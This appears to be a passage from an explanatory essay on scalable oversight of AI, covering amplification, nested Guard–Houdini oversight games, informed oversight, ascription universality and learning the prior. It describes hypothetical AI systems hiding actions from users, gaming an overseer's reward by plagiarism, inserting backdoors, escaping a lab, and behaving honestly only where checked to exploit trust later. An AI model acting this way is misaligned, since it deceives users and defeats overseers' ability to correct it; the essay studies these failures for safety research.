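Dai thought the loss would affect more than skill at the task. People also rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they work out what a request means, what the user would object to, and how to leave the user in control. An overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally without noticing. If the legislature asked for the cheapest railway, such an overseer might leave out maintenance when splitting up the question, because nobody had mentioned it.

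Christiano accepted part of this. He proposed to keep splitting tasks and tolerate the loss of some abilities, which would leave an "impoverished overseer" able to respond only to "the billion most common queries". He hoped that later agents could recover what was missing from outside sources, including people. Dai objected that if agents learn these skills from outside, it isn't clear what amplification adds to ordinary machine learning. Dai also argued that the agents would face the same choice again, because long exchanges with a person might corrupt that person, while short ones wouldn't convey the knowledge the agents need.

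In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished incompetence from betrayal. Dai had imagined an AI system that makes money for its user by secretly hacking a bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called that an easily avoided failure of competence. He wanted instead to rule out a system that hid the hacking *because* the user would otherwise have corrected it. Hiding something takes a deliberate step, so he thought even an overseer with limited understanding might be able to prevent it.

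Another participant thought that overseers who see more would be more capable but easier to corrupt. He wasn't sure that any amount of access would make them both capable enough and safe enough.

Christiano's distinction may protect the user from betrayal, but it doesn't help the analyst endorse the northern section. An engineer with thirty years' experience might look over the whole schedule and sense that something is wrong. If amplification shows that engineer one clause at a time, it loses the kind of understanding the endorsement problem requires.

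### How far can a chain reach?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely a chain of models is to hold. They treat each link as a game between a Guard, which is a trusted model, and a Houdini, a stronger model that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, then

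- the probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

The models also have a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a given game, and that above this minimum its skill at the game rises linearly with general ability until more ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses between perfect players. A gap of 400 points in general ability can therefore correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

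In *nested oversight*, the Guard first oversees a Houdini slightly stronger than itself. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next game, and this repeats up to the strongest Houdini. The process succeeds only if the Guard wins every game, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of winning each game.

Suppose the final Houdini is 400 general points above the first Guard, and each general point is worth one game point to either side. Suppose also that a Guard is 400 game points ahead of a Houdini of the same general ability. With one step, the two advantages cancel out and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With two steps, each Houdini is only 200 general points above its Guard, so each Guard wins 76% of the time, and the chain, which needs both Guards to win, holds 58% of the time. That falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four, because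 each Guard is more likely to win but more Guards have to win.

Without the built-in advantage, smaller steps make success less likely. One step succeeds 9% of the time. With two, each Guard wins 24% of its games, so both win only 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in a game that favours neither side. So the overseer needs some advantage over an agent of equal ability, such as being able to question it at length or look inside it, even if each agent in the induction is only slightly stronger than the last.

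The researchers then had language models play four games against each other and fitted lines to the results. They used those lines to calculate how often a chain with the best number of steps would succeed across a gap of 400 general points.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who are trying to identify it | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
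| Backdoor Code | Puts a hidden fault in a program that the Guard will inspect | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to gain trust and escape from an imaginary AI company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is barely above what a judge would get by picking a side at random, and success rates fall further as the gap widens.

In three of the games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, which is encouraging for longer chains. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more. More capable Houdinis were better at writing faults that worked, although the working faults were no harder to detect.

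Nobody ran a chain, so these percentages are extrapolated from single games. The Houdinis were ordinary models told to deceive, and models that had learned to deceive during training might do it better or differently. The calculation treats the games as independent, but one missed deception could make the next more likely. It also assumes that every defeated Houdini becomes a trusted Guard, but developers who catch an agent cheating still have to train one that doesn't cheat.

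A high success rate might not be enough either, since developers would run such chains repeatedly. If each chain had a 1% chance of failing and developers ran one every month, at least one failure would become more likely than not within six years.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis did little or no better. This seems to favor overseers, though Recchia and colleagues suggest that the more capable judges in Debate may simply have known more of the answers, because the questions didn't get harder as the debaters got better. If so, the Debate result is weak evidence of how well a judge would do when it has to rely on the debate.

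## Must the overseer know everything the trained system knows?

An overseer far more skilled than the agent may still lack the fact that makes the agent's action bad. Christiano's original example was plagiarism. Suppose an overseer rewards an agent for making new pictures, and the agent copies an obscure painting from its training data. The overseer knows more about art than the agent does and would spot the copying immediately if it saw the two pictures together. But it has never seen the original painting, so it gives the copy a high rating, and training pushes the agent to copy more.

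Christiano called this the problem of *informed oversight*. The overseer needs to know whatever the agent knows that bears on whether its action is good. *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives a more formal version. The overseer's reward R(y) for an output y can differ from the output's true value U(y), provided the agent can't predict the error. The output that the agent expects to earn the highest reward is then also the one it expects to be best.

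Suppose an honest picture is worth 0.6 and a copy is worth nothing. The overseer can rate honest pictures 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low without doing harm, if the agent can't tell which. A copy gets 0.9 unless the overseer recognises the original. If the overseer recognises it one time in a thousand, copying scores about 0.9 on average, and the agent can count on the error. As with the tax audits, a large enough penalty would make copying score worse on average than honest work, but an agent that learns by trial and error would make about a thousand copies before it was first penalised.

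A LessWrong version of the entry, also called *Informed oversight*, considers showing the overseer the agent's thought processes as well as its output. The overseer would then have all the agent's information, but could use it only if it understood something about how the agent works internally. Christiano made a similar point about an agent that defends a computer network. An overseer could read every bit that crosses an interface and still have almost no idea whether an attack was under way.

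He traced the agent's advantage to training. A network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters a little at a time, can learn facts that the overseer may never find by reasoning explicitly about the same data.

### What does a computation believe?

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) proposed a condition, *ascription universality*, under which an overseer would never be at this disadvantage. Roughly, it requires a question-answering system, A, to be better informed than the computation it oversees, C. Here, A is the amplified overseer and C is the agent or the process that trains it.

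We can find out what A believes by asking. If we ask whether the treasury guarantees the railway's bonds and A answers "probably", then A believes it probably does. This method may fail for C, which might not answer questions or might answer them dishonestly. Christiano therefore considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. "Belief" is only a way of describing what a computation does, so C doesn't need anything like a mind to have beliefs.

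We can treat C as if it were pursuing some goal and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible. For example, a chess program's moves might imply a belief that a pawn is worth three moves' head start. We can also ask how C's output would change if the facts were different. Christiano imagines a program that outputs 1 for the number 113,327 but would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, which is a reason to say it "knows" the number is prime. He wasn't sure anyone could make this precise, because it requires supposing that a fact of arithmetic were false.

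The agent that recommends building the northern section of the railway first might say it has no idea whether contractors on earlier projects postponed repairs. But suppose it would have recommended a different schedule if they had done the repairs on time. We could then ascribe to it the belief that the contractors postponed repairs, and a universal overseer would have to take that belief into account.

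An ascription of beliefs to C is reasonable only if it doesn't itself supply the knowledge it credits to C. A program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to say that the program knows the theorem. Christiano later said that arbitrary ascriptions would do no harm, because C's beliefs are hard for the overseer to beat only where C's own computation makes them accurate.

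### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No overseer A can be closer to the truth than C on every question, so that is too strict a definition of A being better informed than C. C will sometimes make a lucky guess, and learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. For example, an analyst who learns that a contractor has won an award for punctuality will expect the railway to open on time, and may be wrong.

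Christiano instead asks whom a third party would trust. Let E₁ be A's beliefs, E₂ the beliefs ascribed to C, and E the beliefs of whoever is comparing them, such as a safety engineer. Then E₁ *dominates* E₂ from the engineer's point of view if

- E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here X is any bounded quantity, no longer an agent or a strategy. For example, X could equal 1 if contractors postponed repairs and 0 if they didn't. E₁[X] is A's estimate of X, which in this example is the probability that they postponed repairs. Φ(E₁, E₂) is some information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that whatever the engineer learns about A's and C's beliefs, the engineer's own estimate of X must match what the engineer expects A's estimate to be.

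Suppose the engineer first thinks there is a 40% chance that contractors postponed repairs, then learns that A's estimate is 80% and C's is 30%. Dominance requires the engineer to move to 80%. If the engineer settles on 70% because C might have noticed something that A missed, A doesn't dominate C.

The information can also be vaguer. Suppose the engineer hears only that C's estimate is above 50%, and concludes that A's estimate is 90% with probability two-thirds and 60% with probability one-third. A's expected estimate is then 80%, so the engineer must again put the chance of postponed repairs at 80%. The equation has to hold for every such piece of information and every quantity X, so satisfying it takes far more than a general impression that A is cleverer than C.

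Two systems that give identical answers can differ in whether they dominate. For example, if one calculates the cost of a bridge and the other has the right figure written into its code, an engineer may trust only the first.

The definition also has trouble with quantities that depend on A's own beliefs. Let X be 1 if A's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An engineer who learns that A's estimate is 0.3 can work out that X is 1, and so cannot adopt 0.3 as their own estimate. Christiano restricted Φ to "nice" properties, which are simple to define and satisfy a continuity condition, but wasn't sure he had found exactly the right definition.

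### Matching the overseer to the agent

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because a larger one is always possible. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, written A[C], with a member for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates all the beliefs anyone could reasonably ascribe to C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program with a modest slowdown. For example, he hoped that max-HCH with budget k × n would dominate max-HCH with budget n, for some fixed number k.

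There are two versions of A[C]. The idealised version depends only on how complex C is, and relies on perfect optimisation. For example, it might be a debate between perfect debaters that runs slightly longer when C is more complex. Rohin Shah has explained that perfect optimisation helps so much because it effortlessly finds the most important consideration anyone could raise, which leaves only the job of presenting it properly.

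In the practical version, optimisation is imperfect, but A[C] can use C itself as a hint. If C trains a neural network, the debaters could share the network's weights and internal activity throughout training and point to individual examples in its data.

A[C] develops as C does, so the analyst needn't understand the northern-section strategy before training begins or wait for a later agent to explain it. While training on thousands of old budgets adjusts the agent's parameters, the overseer's helpers can consult both the budgets and the parameters. If the agent comes to rely on the fact that contractors postponed repairs, the helpers should be able to tell the analyst so by the time the agent first recommends the schedule. In the toy model of depth, the overseer's reach, k + e, would then keep up with training's reach, k + g, in every round.

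If A[C] were universal, a simple argument would show that its rewards favour the right actions. Suppose the overseer expects one schedule to be worth 0.8 and another 0.6, and rewards them accordingly. The agent picks the first. We trust the overseer's estimates over the agent's and our own, so we must also expect the first schedule to be better. The argument assumes that the agent chooses the action with the higher reward, but it may stop doing so in situations unlike its training.

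Wei Dai asked how dominance would stop C from tricking A[C]. Christiano imagined C proposing a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker could use to take control. If the backdoor would really work, A[C] should know about it too. C could still get lucky with an assumption that A[C] considers foolish, but we would have no reason to expect this beforehand.

Training makes lucky tricks more likely, because it tries many computations and keeps those that score well. Christiano's answer was to let C be the whole process, including the selection. Hubinger gave another reason to do this. Suppose a model searches for ways to betray its users, and training then compresses the results into something like a table of responses. We might not ascribe any beliefs to the table, so an overseer could dominate the finished model and still not know about the plan. An overseer who dominates the whole training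 process would also have to know about the search that produced the table.

### From predictions to understanding

A universal overseer can't dismiss a method just because it is opaque. For example, a program might search through many simpler programs, keep one that labels old photographs correctly, and run it on a new photograph. We would expect the new label to be right even if nobody could say how the chosen program works. The overseer must therefore learn what the chosen program's success on the old photographs implies about the new one. Christiano considered several kinds of program that such a search might find.

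The easiest kind makes deductions. For example, f might predict how poker players will behave from the rules of the game and an assumption that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. HCH can follow the same deductions and check how well they fit past hands. Suppose HCH starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assumption about Bob is true, and each of 20 past hands is twice as likely if it is true than if it is false. The odds double 20 times, to more than 1,000 to 1 in favour. Once HCH accepts the assumption, it can repeat f's remaining deductions and reach the same conclusions.

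It is harder to dominate a program that simulates the physical world. Suppose f predicts what will happen in a room by tracking every atom in it, and that Alice and Bob are in the room. HCH can learn from f's record that the physics is accurate. But the simulation also contains information about what Alice and Bob are doing, and it describes them only as atoms. HCH needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that translates facts about atoms into facts about people. It can search for a rule that explains things it already knows, such as that Alice is sitting down. Christiano hoped that finding this rule wouldn't be much harder than finding f, because a model that predicts facts about people must already encode part of the translation. (Imitative generalisation, a later proposal, searches directly for background knowledge that a person finds plausible.)

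Christiano's third kind of program uses reasoning that no person would use. It predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row and column stands for a yes-or-no claim, and the entry where row i meets column j works like the probability that claims i and j are both true. Known facts and logical relations between the claims limit what the entries can be. Of all the tables that fit these limits, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and reads its prediction from the top left entry.

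A made-up table with two claims shows how this works. Claim 0 is that the market will rise, and claim 1, which we know to be true, is that today is Tuesday. Let p be the probability of claim 0. Since claim 1 is certain, the probability that both are true is also p, and the table is

| | Market rises | Today is Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Market rises | p | p |
| Today is Tuesday | p | 1 |

The determinant is p × 1 − p × p, or p − p², which is largest when p is 0.5. So f predicts a 50% chance, which is sensible when the only known fact is unrelated to the market. With thousands of claims, f might predict the market very well, and the rest of the table might contain accurate beliefs about the economy that nobody asked for.

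There is an argument that a large determinant should lead to sensible beliefs, but Christiano didn't think a universal overseer could depend on having it. The argument might be much harder to find than f, and a version people can follow might be far longer than f. He also doubted that every good method has such an argument behind it. Without one, the overseer would have to learn to trust the table from its track record alone.

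The overseer can easily learn that f predicts the market well, but it also has to work out which claim each row represents and whether to believe the other entries. Christiano compared two explanations of f's success. In the first, the table happens to obey the known constraints and also happens to predict well. In the second, tables with large determinants really do describe the world, which would explain both facts. If the two coincidences in the first took 40 bits to describe and the second took 30, a reasoner who prefers simple explanations would start out considering the second explanation about 1,000 times as likely. Nobody has shown that the actual description lengths differ in this way, and Christiano called the discussion pretty speculative.

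He was less worried about agents that design other agents. If f invents a new method g by reasoning, an overseer who already dominates f will learn why f expected g to work and can use those reasons to understand g. The overseer has no such reasons to draw on when training finds a method by trial and error.

### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan became famous for stating deep theorems without proofs. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu imagines an AI system that finds theorems in the same way. People can check theorems step by step, and mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's. But Zhu saw no reason to think that breaking reasoning into explicit steps would reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them. If HCH can't reproduce it, HCH may not be universal.

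Christiano replied that a universal reasoner can use an intuition simply because it works. Suppose the system has proposed 1,000 theorems, and mathematicians have proved 900 and refuted none. HCH can conclude that the system tends to be right and place some trust in the other 100 without reproducing the intuition behind them.

HCH has to do more work when the same intuition also supports claims that nobody can check. The system's past answers are equally consistent with it always stating truths and with it stating truths only where people can check. A system with aims of its own might do the latter to earn trust and exploit it later. HCH would therefore need to know what was going on inside the system.

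Dai thought that HCH might give the second hypothesis a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He added that a system that is reliable only on checkable questions probably isn't catastrophic unless it is also working to make things go wrong. Dai asked in reply whether the probability didn't have to be negligible. It would have to be negligible in a long chain of agents, because even small risks of misplaced trust add up.

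Dai also questioned how much computation HCH would need. He guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem-prover operated and then copy its reasoning. Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate any computation of size N with a budget of k × N. If k is 3, HCH needs a budget of 3,000 to dominate a computation of size 1,000. But if the budget needed to work out how a computation operates grows with the square of its size, HCH needs a million, and no fixed k will be enough as N increases. Dai thought the required budget could grow faster than any fixed power of N, since HCH might first have to develop new theories, such as a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

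Ramanujan may be a weaker example than the legend suggests. One reply to Zhu looked at a puzzle about house numbers on a street, which Ramanujan is supposed to have solved instantly. The puzzle reduces to a well-known type of equation, which an experienced mathematician could recognise within a minute. Ramanujan is also said to have noticed, on hearing that Hardy's taxi was number 1,729, that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to England. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

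That makes it more plausible that HCH could reason as Ramanujan did, but it doesn't solve Zhu's problem. Ramanujan used ideas that other mathematicians could learn, and he left notebooks, but a neural network that has learned to find theorems may use ideas they couldn't learn and leave no notes.

Another reply suggested a weaker requirement, under which HCH could reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. This is the cautious developer's policy with a limit on how much effort the developer will put into understanding a strategy.

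### Facts without mechanisms

Dai argued that if an overseer must understand everything a network does, then training the network is in effect writing a program by hand. Gradient descent adjusts millions of numbers in small steps towards whatever the overseer rewards, and the overseer would have to understand each step. Ordinary programming would probably be faster, and it would be surprising if such a slow method could compete with training that nobody has to understand.

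He later asked whether the overseer needed to understand the model only well enough to be sure that it wasn't doing anything malign. Christiano answered that the overseer has to understand what facts the model "knows", whether or not they have anything to do with harm, but that this is still narrower than fully understanding what the model is doing.

Christiano's example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He thought it probably contains no knowledge that we lack, yet running it is far easier than choosing all the numbers by hand. Suppose a program studies 200 railways and estimates that each extra kilometre of tunnel adds £150 million to the cost. An overseer can learn that estimate and check it against the records without following the calculation.

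So universality doesn't reduce training to hand-programming, as Dai feared it would, but it may still take a lot of work. In linear regression, each important number has a label, such as the cost of a kilometre of tunnel, but in the table with the large determinant, or in a neural network, the overseer has to find the labels too. An overseer who looked only for malign intentions could skip most of that work but might miss the plagiarised painting, since an agent can copy a picture without intending any harm.

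### Trust depends on who is judging

Dominance is relative to some person's beliefs, E, and A has to know everything that person knows. Dai pointed out that the equation fails if X is a random number the person has just thought of. Christiano accepted this and wanted a better definition. For the same reason, a debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he does. Engineers at Google might conclude that their system serves its users well, while the users, who hold different beliefs, disagree.

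The safety engineer can also be wrong to trust A. If every piece of information about A and C leads the engineer to side with A, A dominates C from the engineer's point of view, even if A won that trust with convincing but invalid arguments. Shah noticed this gap and thought Christiano hoped to close it with further security measures, such as showing people only inputs that are unlikely to mislead them.

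Those measures create a conflict of their own. Christiano defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. To protect the people inside HCH, he proposed splitting each question until every person sees only simple ones. He measured a question's complexity by how unlikely the person would be to pick it when choosing questions at random in sensible ways. A question with a one in 100 million chance of being picked has a complexity of about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is roughly 134 million.

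Developers could test part of this directly. Someone who thinks up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano estimated that such a team could learn whether 100 million random questions include an attack by concentrating on the questions most likely to cause trouble. He felt fairly safe relying on a person to withstand that many questions, but fairly unsafe if there were 10³⁰.

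But the result is the impoverished overseer from Dai and Christiano's earlier discussion, who has lost skills such as translation. If the safety engineer can translate French and HCH no longer can, the engineer knows things that HCH doesn't, so HCH does not meet the definition of universality, however large the tree becomes.

Christiano suggested judging such a system from an equally impoverished point of view. Dai asked why anyone should trust that judgment. Christiano thought we should be pretty happy if we could show that a person who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to be safe, although the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted. He admitted that this risked begging the question, because somebody has to decide that the impoverished point of view is good enough.

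Leaving people's inputs unrestricted doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano didn't think any of his idealised systems would be universal if people could receive arbitrary complex messages, because some would probably make people behave badly. He hoped for a range of inputs narrow enough to be safe and wide enough for a large group to work out anything it needed, but nobody has shown that such a range exists.

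Christiano's candidates for a practical version were debate and max-HCH trained jointly with C, and HCH with tools for seeing what C is computing. He thought that none of them was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism, even if the idealised version turned out to be universal. Using the training run as a hint might therefore let the analyst avoid the endorsement problem, but there is no method yet for doing so.

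### DeepMind's standard

Google DeepMind adopted a similar aim in 2025, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues call *amplified oversight* in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The overseer should judge as well as a person who knew every reason behind the system's output and could think about the right decision for as long as they liked. Shah and colleagues propose getting close to this by using AI systems to help find the reasons, for example through a debate between two copies of a model.

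This standard avoids some of the trouble with E. It compares real oversight with the judgement of an idealised person, so a flawed overseer doesn't pass merely because a safety engineer trusts it. But nobody can consult the idealised person, and developers would still have to estimate how far a real overseer falls short of that judgement. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and splitting a hard question into simpler ones would not fix that.

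The two standards also differ in what the overseer has to know. Ascription universality covers every belief we could reasonably ascribe to the agent, while DeepMind's standard mentions only the reasons for the agent's output. Suppose the agent's parameters contain good evidence that the northern section's main contractor is nearly bankrupt, but that evidence played no part in the agent's recommendation. A universal overseer would know about the contractor, but an overseer who knew only the agent's reasons might not, even with unlimited time to think.

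Elsewhere in their plan, Shah and colleagues use a broader idea of knowledge. They define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and count even an "instinctive" bias as knowledge. An agent that had learned to favour schedules with hidden repair costs could be misaligned in this sense even if it never reasoned about repairs.

Both standards require a way to get information out of a trained network. Shah and colleagues would like overseers to use interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, to learn about a model's reasoning and check whether its explanations are faithful. In 2025 they called the field "still quite nascent" and said it did not yet make these uses possible. An analyst judging the northern section with the tools they describe could ask the agent for its reasons and have another copy criticise them, but could not confirm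 from the network itself that nothing important was missing.

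## Can the overseer approve a rule for choosing strategies instead?

The overseer could decide beforehand how to choose the knowledge an agent relies on, instead of trying to extract knowledge from a finished network. The analyst would fix a scoring rule before training starts, and a search would then find the set of beliefs about railways that scores highest. The analyst would have approved the rule without seeing any of those beliefs. Christiano (2020) proposed a rule of this kind in *Learning the prior*. Of all the answers to the endorsement problem, it comes closest to approving something before it exists.

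### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it with an example about dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Some people have to name the breed of each dog in a large set of photographs, D′. They know what a breed is but not what every breed looks like, and they have no guidebook. They also have another set of photographs, D, labelled with the correct breeds. All the huskies in D happen to be on snow, while some of those in D′ are on grass.

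Two rules label the huskies in D equally well:

- A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
- A picture with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky.

Nothing in D leads a neural network to learn the first rule, and if it learns the second, it will misclassify the huskies on grass. A person who had never seen a husky would still reject the second rule, because a breed name describes the dog, not the ground it stands on.

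The *prior* probability of a hypothesis is how likely somebody thinks it is before looking at the data. A network has something like a prior, since its design and training make some rules easier to learn than others. Christiano objected that this prior depends on details such as the exact optimisation method, and is very far from what a person would believe after learning from the same data.

The ambiguity in the system that found theorems by intuition also arises when an agent answers questions. The policies "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would give" may fit equally well wherever people can check the answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, sets out Christiano's argument that the second policy may be simpler for a network to learn, because it involves only things that people can verify.

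### How the scoring works

Christiano built up to his rule through easier cases. If there were only a few old railway projects and a few new questions, the analyst could study the projects and answer the questions directly. If there were too many new questions, the analyst could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to predict the analyst's answers to the rest. Neural networks do this well because the remaining questions come from the same pool as the sample. The analyst still takes the risky step of generalizing from old projects to new ones, so the network doesn't have to.

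With billions of old examples, nobody can study them all. The search therefore looks for background knowledge, z, that a person could use in their place. In the simplest version, z is a few pages of text with some methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions, and estimates of important quantities. The estimates can be uncertain, such as a range instead of a single figure. The search chooses the z that maximises

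- log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P_H(z) is the probability that the human, H, gives to z before seeing any data. Each xᵢ is an example from D, such as a photograph, and yᵢ is its correct label. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability H would give to that label assuming z is true, and Σ sums the logarithms over all the examples. If the examples are independent given z, then by Bayes' rule the highest-scoring z is the one H would find most probable after studying all of D.

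For the dogs, z is a set of written instructions for recognising each breed, and Barnes's procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various versions of z are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how likely each label in D is if a given z is true, and a second model learns to predict those judgements.
3. A search uses both models to find the z with the highest score. As it reaches new versions of z, people judge those too, so that the models stay accurate.
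4. People receive the winning z and use it to label a random sample of D′. A third model learns to predict their labels, then labels the rest.

Few people could give a sensible number for P_H(z), so Barnes would ask people to compare two versions of z, or two labels, and work out the scores from their choices. Nobody has to think about more than one photograph at a time.

A made-up example illustrates the effect of the prior. Suppose D contains records of old railway projects. According to z_A, projects cost less when work starts on the section with the least familiar ground, because contractors can then bid for the rest with better information. According to z_B, they cost less when the first section has an even number of stations, apart from a long list of exceptions.

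| | Prior, P_H(z) | Fit to the records | Prior × fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_A | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| z_B | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁵ |

A search based only on fit would choose z_B, which fits the records 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times better. Christiano's rule chooses z_A, which is 2⁵ (32) times more probable overall.

More data can reverse this. With twice as many records and the same pattern, the totals would be 2⁻⁹⁰ for z_A and 2⁻⁸⁰ for z_B, and the rule would choose z_B. That seems right, since a theory that keeps predicting well deserves some belief however odd it looked at first. The rule can therefore select knowledge the analyst would have thought unlikely. The snow rule, however, fits D exactly as well as the wolf rule does, so the prior would still decide between them even after a million more huskies on snow.

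### Reasons that do some work

Suppose the northern section looks cheap only because contractors postpone repairs. An ordinary network could use this regularity to predict construction costs without anyone knowing. If the search puts the regularity into z, the analyst can read it there, even if they hadn't thought of it before training, and apply it to a question that the records don't answer directly, such as what the railway will cost once somebody does the repairs.

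Richard Ngo, commenting on Barnes's post, asked how this differed from a simpler scheme in which developers train a system to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes answered that the simpler scheme does not ensure that the explanation reflects the reasoning behind the prediction. For example, a network could label huskies by detecting snow but write a sensible explanation about fur and ears. That explanation would not help readers predict how the network would label a husky on grass.

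Under Christiano's rule, people use z to make the predictions, so z doesn't accompany a separate prediction. It scores well only if people's predictions are right. If z left out the postponed repairs, an analyst relying on it would misjudge the old projects, and z's score would fall.

Another commenter suspected that the model trained to predict people's answers might learn facts about the data, so that z no longer had to contain them. Christiano replied that developers train this model only to match what a person would say when given z, whether or not the person is right. A fact can raise the score only if it is in z and changes what the person says.

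The scheme could still select a z that works for the wrong reasons, because the fit term rewards text that leads people to the right label even if the text is false. A search over z could find codes like those in the loan summaries. The prior is supposed to rule these out, but the search also favours whatever people find plausible. It therefore puts the same pressure on the overseer's judgement as max-HCH does, although a misleading z must also predict the data.

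### When z is too long to read

Barnes asks what instructions a blind person would need to label the photographs. The person would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are long before they could identify a dog. Writing down everything a vision network knows would take an extremely long text, and it is even less clear how to write instructions that would help a person with a subject such as protein folding.

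Christiano accepted that z might have to be as large as a library. Nobody would read all of it; the analyst would consult it through amplification or debate, seeing only the passages relevant to the question. A second model could even replace the stored text by generating any page on request.

The circularity returns here because a person can score a large z only with help from a system that has read it, and Barnes notes that this system must already be aligned. The rule was meant to supply knowledge that the overseer's helpers lacked, but the overseer needs trustworthy helpers to apply it. The analyst approved "choose whatever I would find most plausible, given the data" in advance, but needs those helpers to work out what that is when z is large.

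The method may still make the helpers' job easier. Barnes says that when an amplified overseer without z faces a question whose answer depends on all of D, it can work through D again each time, refuse to trust the agent's answer, or hope that the answer is correct. With z, the learning from D happens once, and the overseer can use the result for every later question.

About a year after his original post, Christiano moved away from the idea of an enormous library. He thought z would have to be roughly the same size as the ordinary, unsafe network that developers would otherwise have used, and reflect its structure. Barnes had described one such version, in which z is a neural network with notes attached to its parts. A note might say that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. A blind person could then label photographs by checking which parts were active, without having to understand the calculations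 underneath.

But the notes may be wrong. If somebody labelled the snow detector "husky detector", the labels in D would be predicted just as well. A person would have to notice that ears, tail and fur play no part in activating the detector, and judge the note implausible for that reason. Barnes said it wasn't clear what notes would let a person understand a network well enough to do this. A universal overseer would need much the same understanding.

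### How plausible is a library?

Using a large z is probably easier than judging it. To label one photograph, a person needs only the passages about dogs that look like the one in the picture, but P_H(z) depends on all of z.

Ngo doubted that people could supply this number. He wrote that people are really bad at assigning priors even to relatively simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. He had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a conjunction of many big claims about the world. An overseer couldn't derive it from the priors of the individual claims, because the claims might interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

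Barnes replied that nobody has a better prior than an amplified human's best one. If amplified humans decided that the network's own prior was better, they could use that. As she saw it, scientists mostly collect data and check how well theories fit, but they still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit equally well. She also pointed out that a person wouldn't have to calculate P_H(z) directly and could just say whether a given change made z more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how much of an obstacle would remain.

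Comparisons are enough for a search, which only has to decide whether to keep each change. But errors in the same direction compound. Suppose 1,000 small edits turn z_A into z_B, and people overrate each new version by 0.7%. These errors multiply the apparent plausibility of z_B by about 1,000. In the example above, z_A was ahead by a factor of 32, so z_B would now look more plausible.

The effect of a single edit can also depend on text far away from it. For example, adding the claim that the treasury guarantees the railway's bonds makes z less plausible if another chapter implies that the guarantee has ended. A person comparing two paragraphs wouldn't know what the other chapter implies.

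In *Learning the smooth prior* (2021), Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, tried to say exactly what makes this hard. He imagined z as a network that can produce a vast number of statements, including "huskies look like wolves" and close variations on it. By changing that statement a little at a time, the network can reach "tomatoes are usually red".

Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. If four of them are versions of the claim about huskies, the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. The fifth, about tomatoes, is unrelated, so the probability that all five are true is about 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59. The error gets much larger with more statements. If z contains 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely, the chance that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000, but if they all restate one claim, it is 99%. An overseer can't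 solve this by sorting the statements into separate groups, because there is no clear point where statements about huskies end and statements about tomatoes begin.

Irving hoped that P_H(z) could be worked out from the probabilities of small groups of statements, which people can judge. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't always work. A slightly stricter version of its example has three claims about one roll:

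- A: the roll is 1 or 2.
- B: the roll is 1 or 3.
- C: the roll is 2 or 3.

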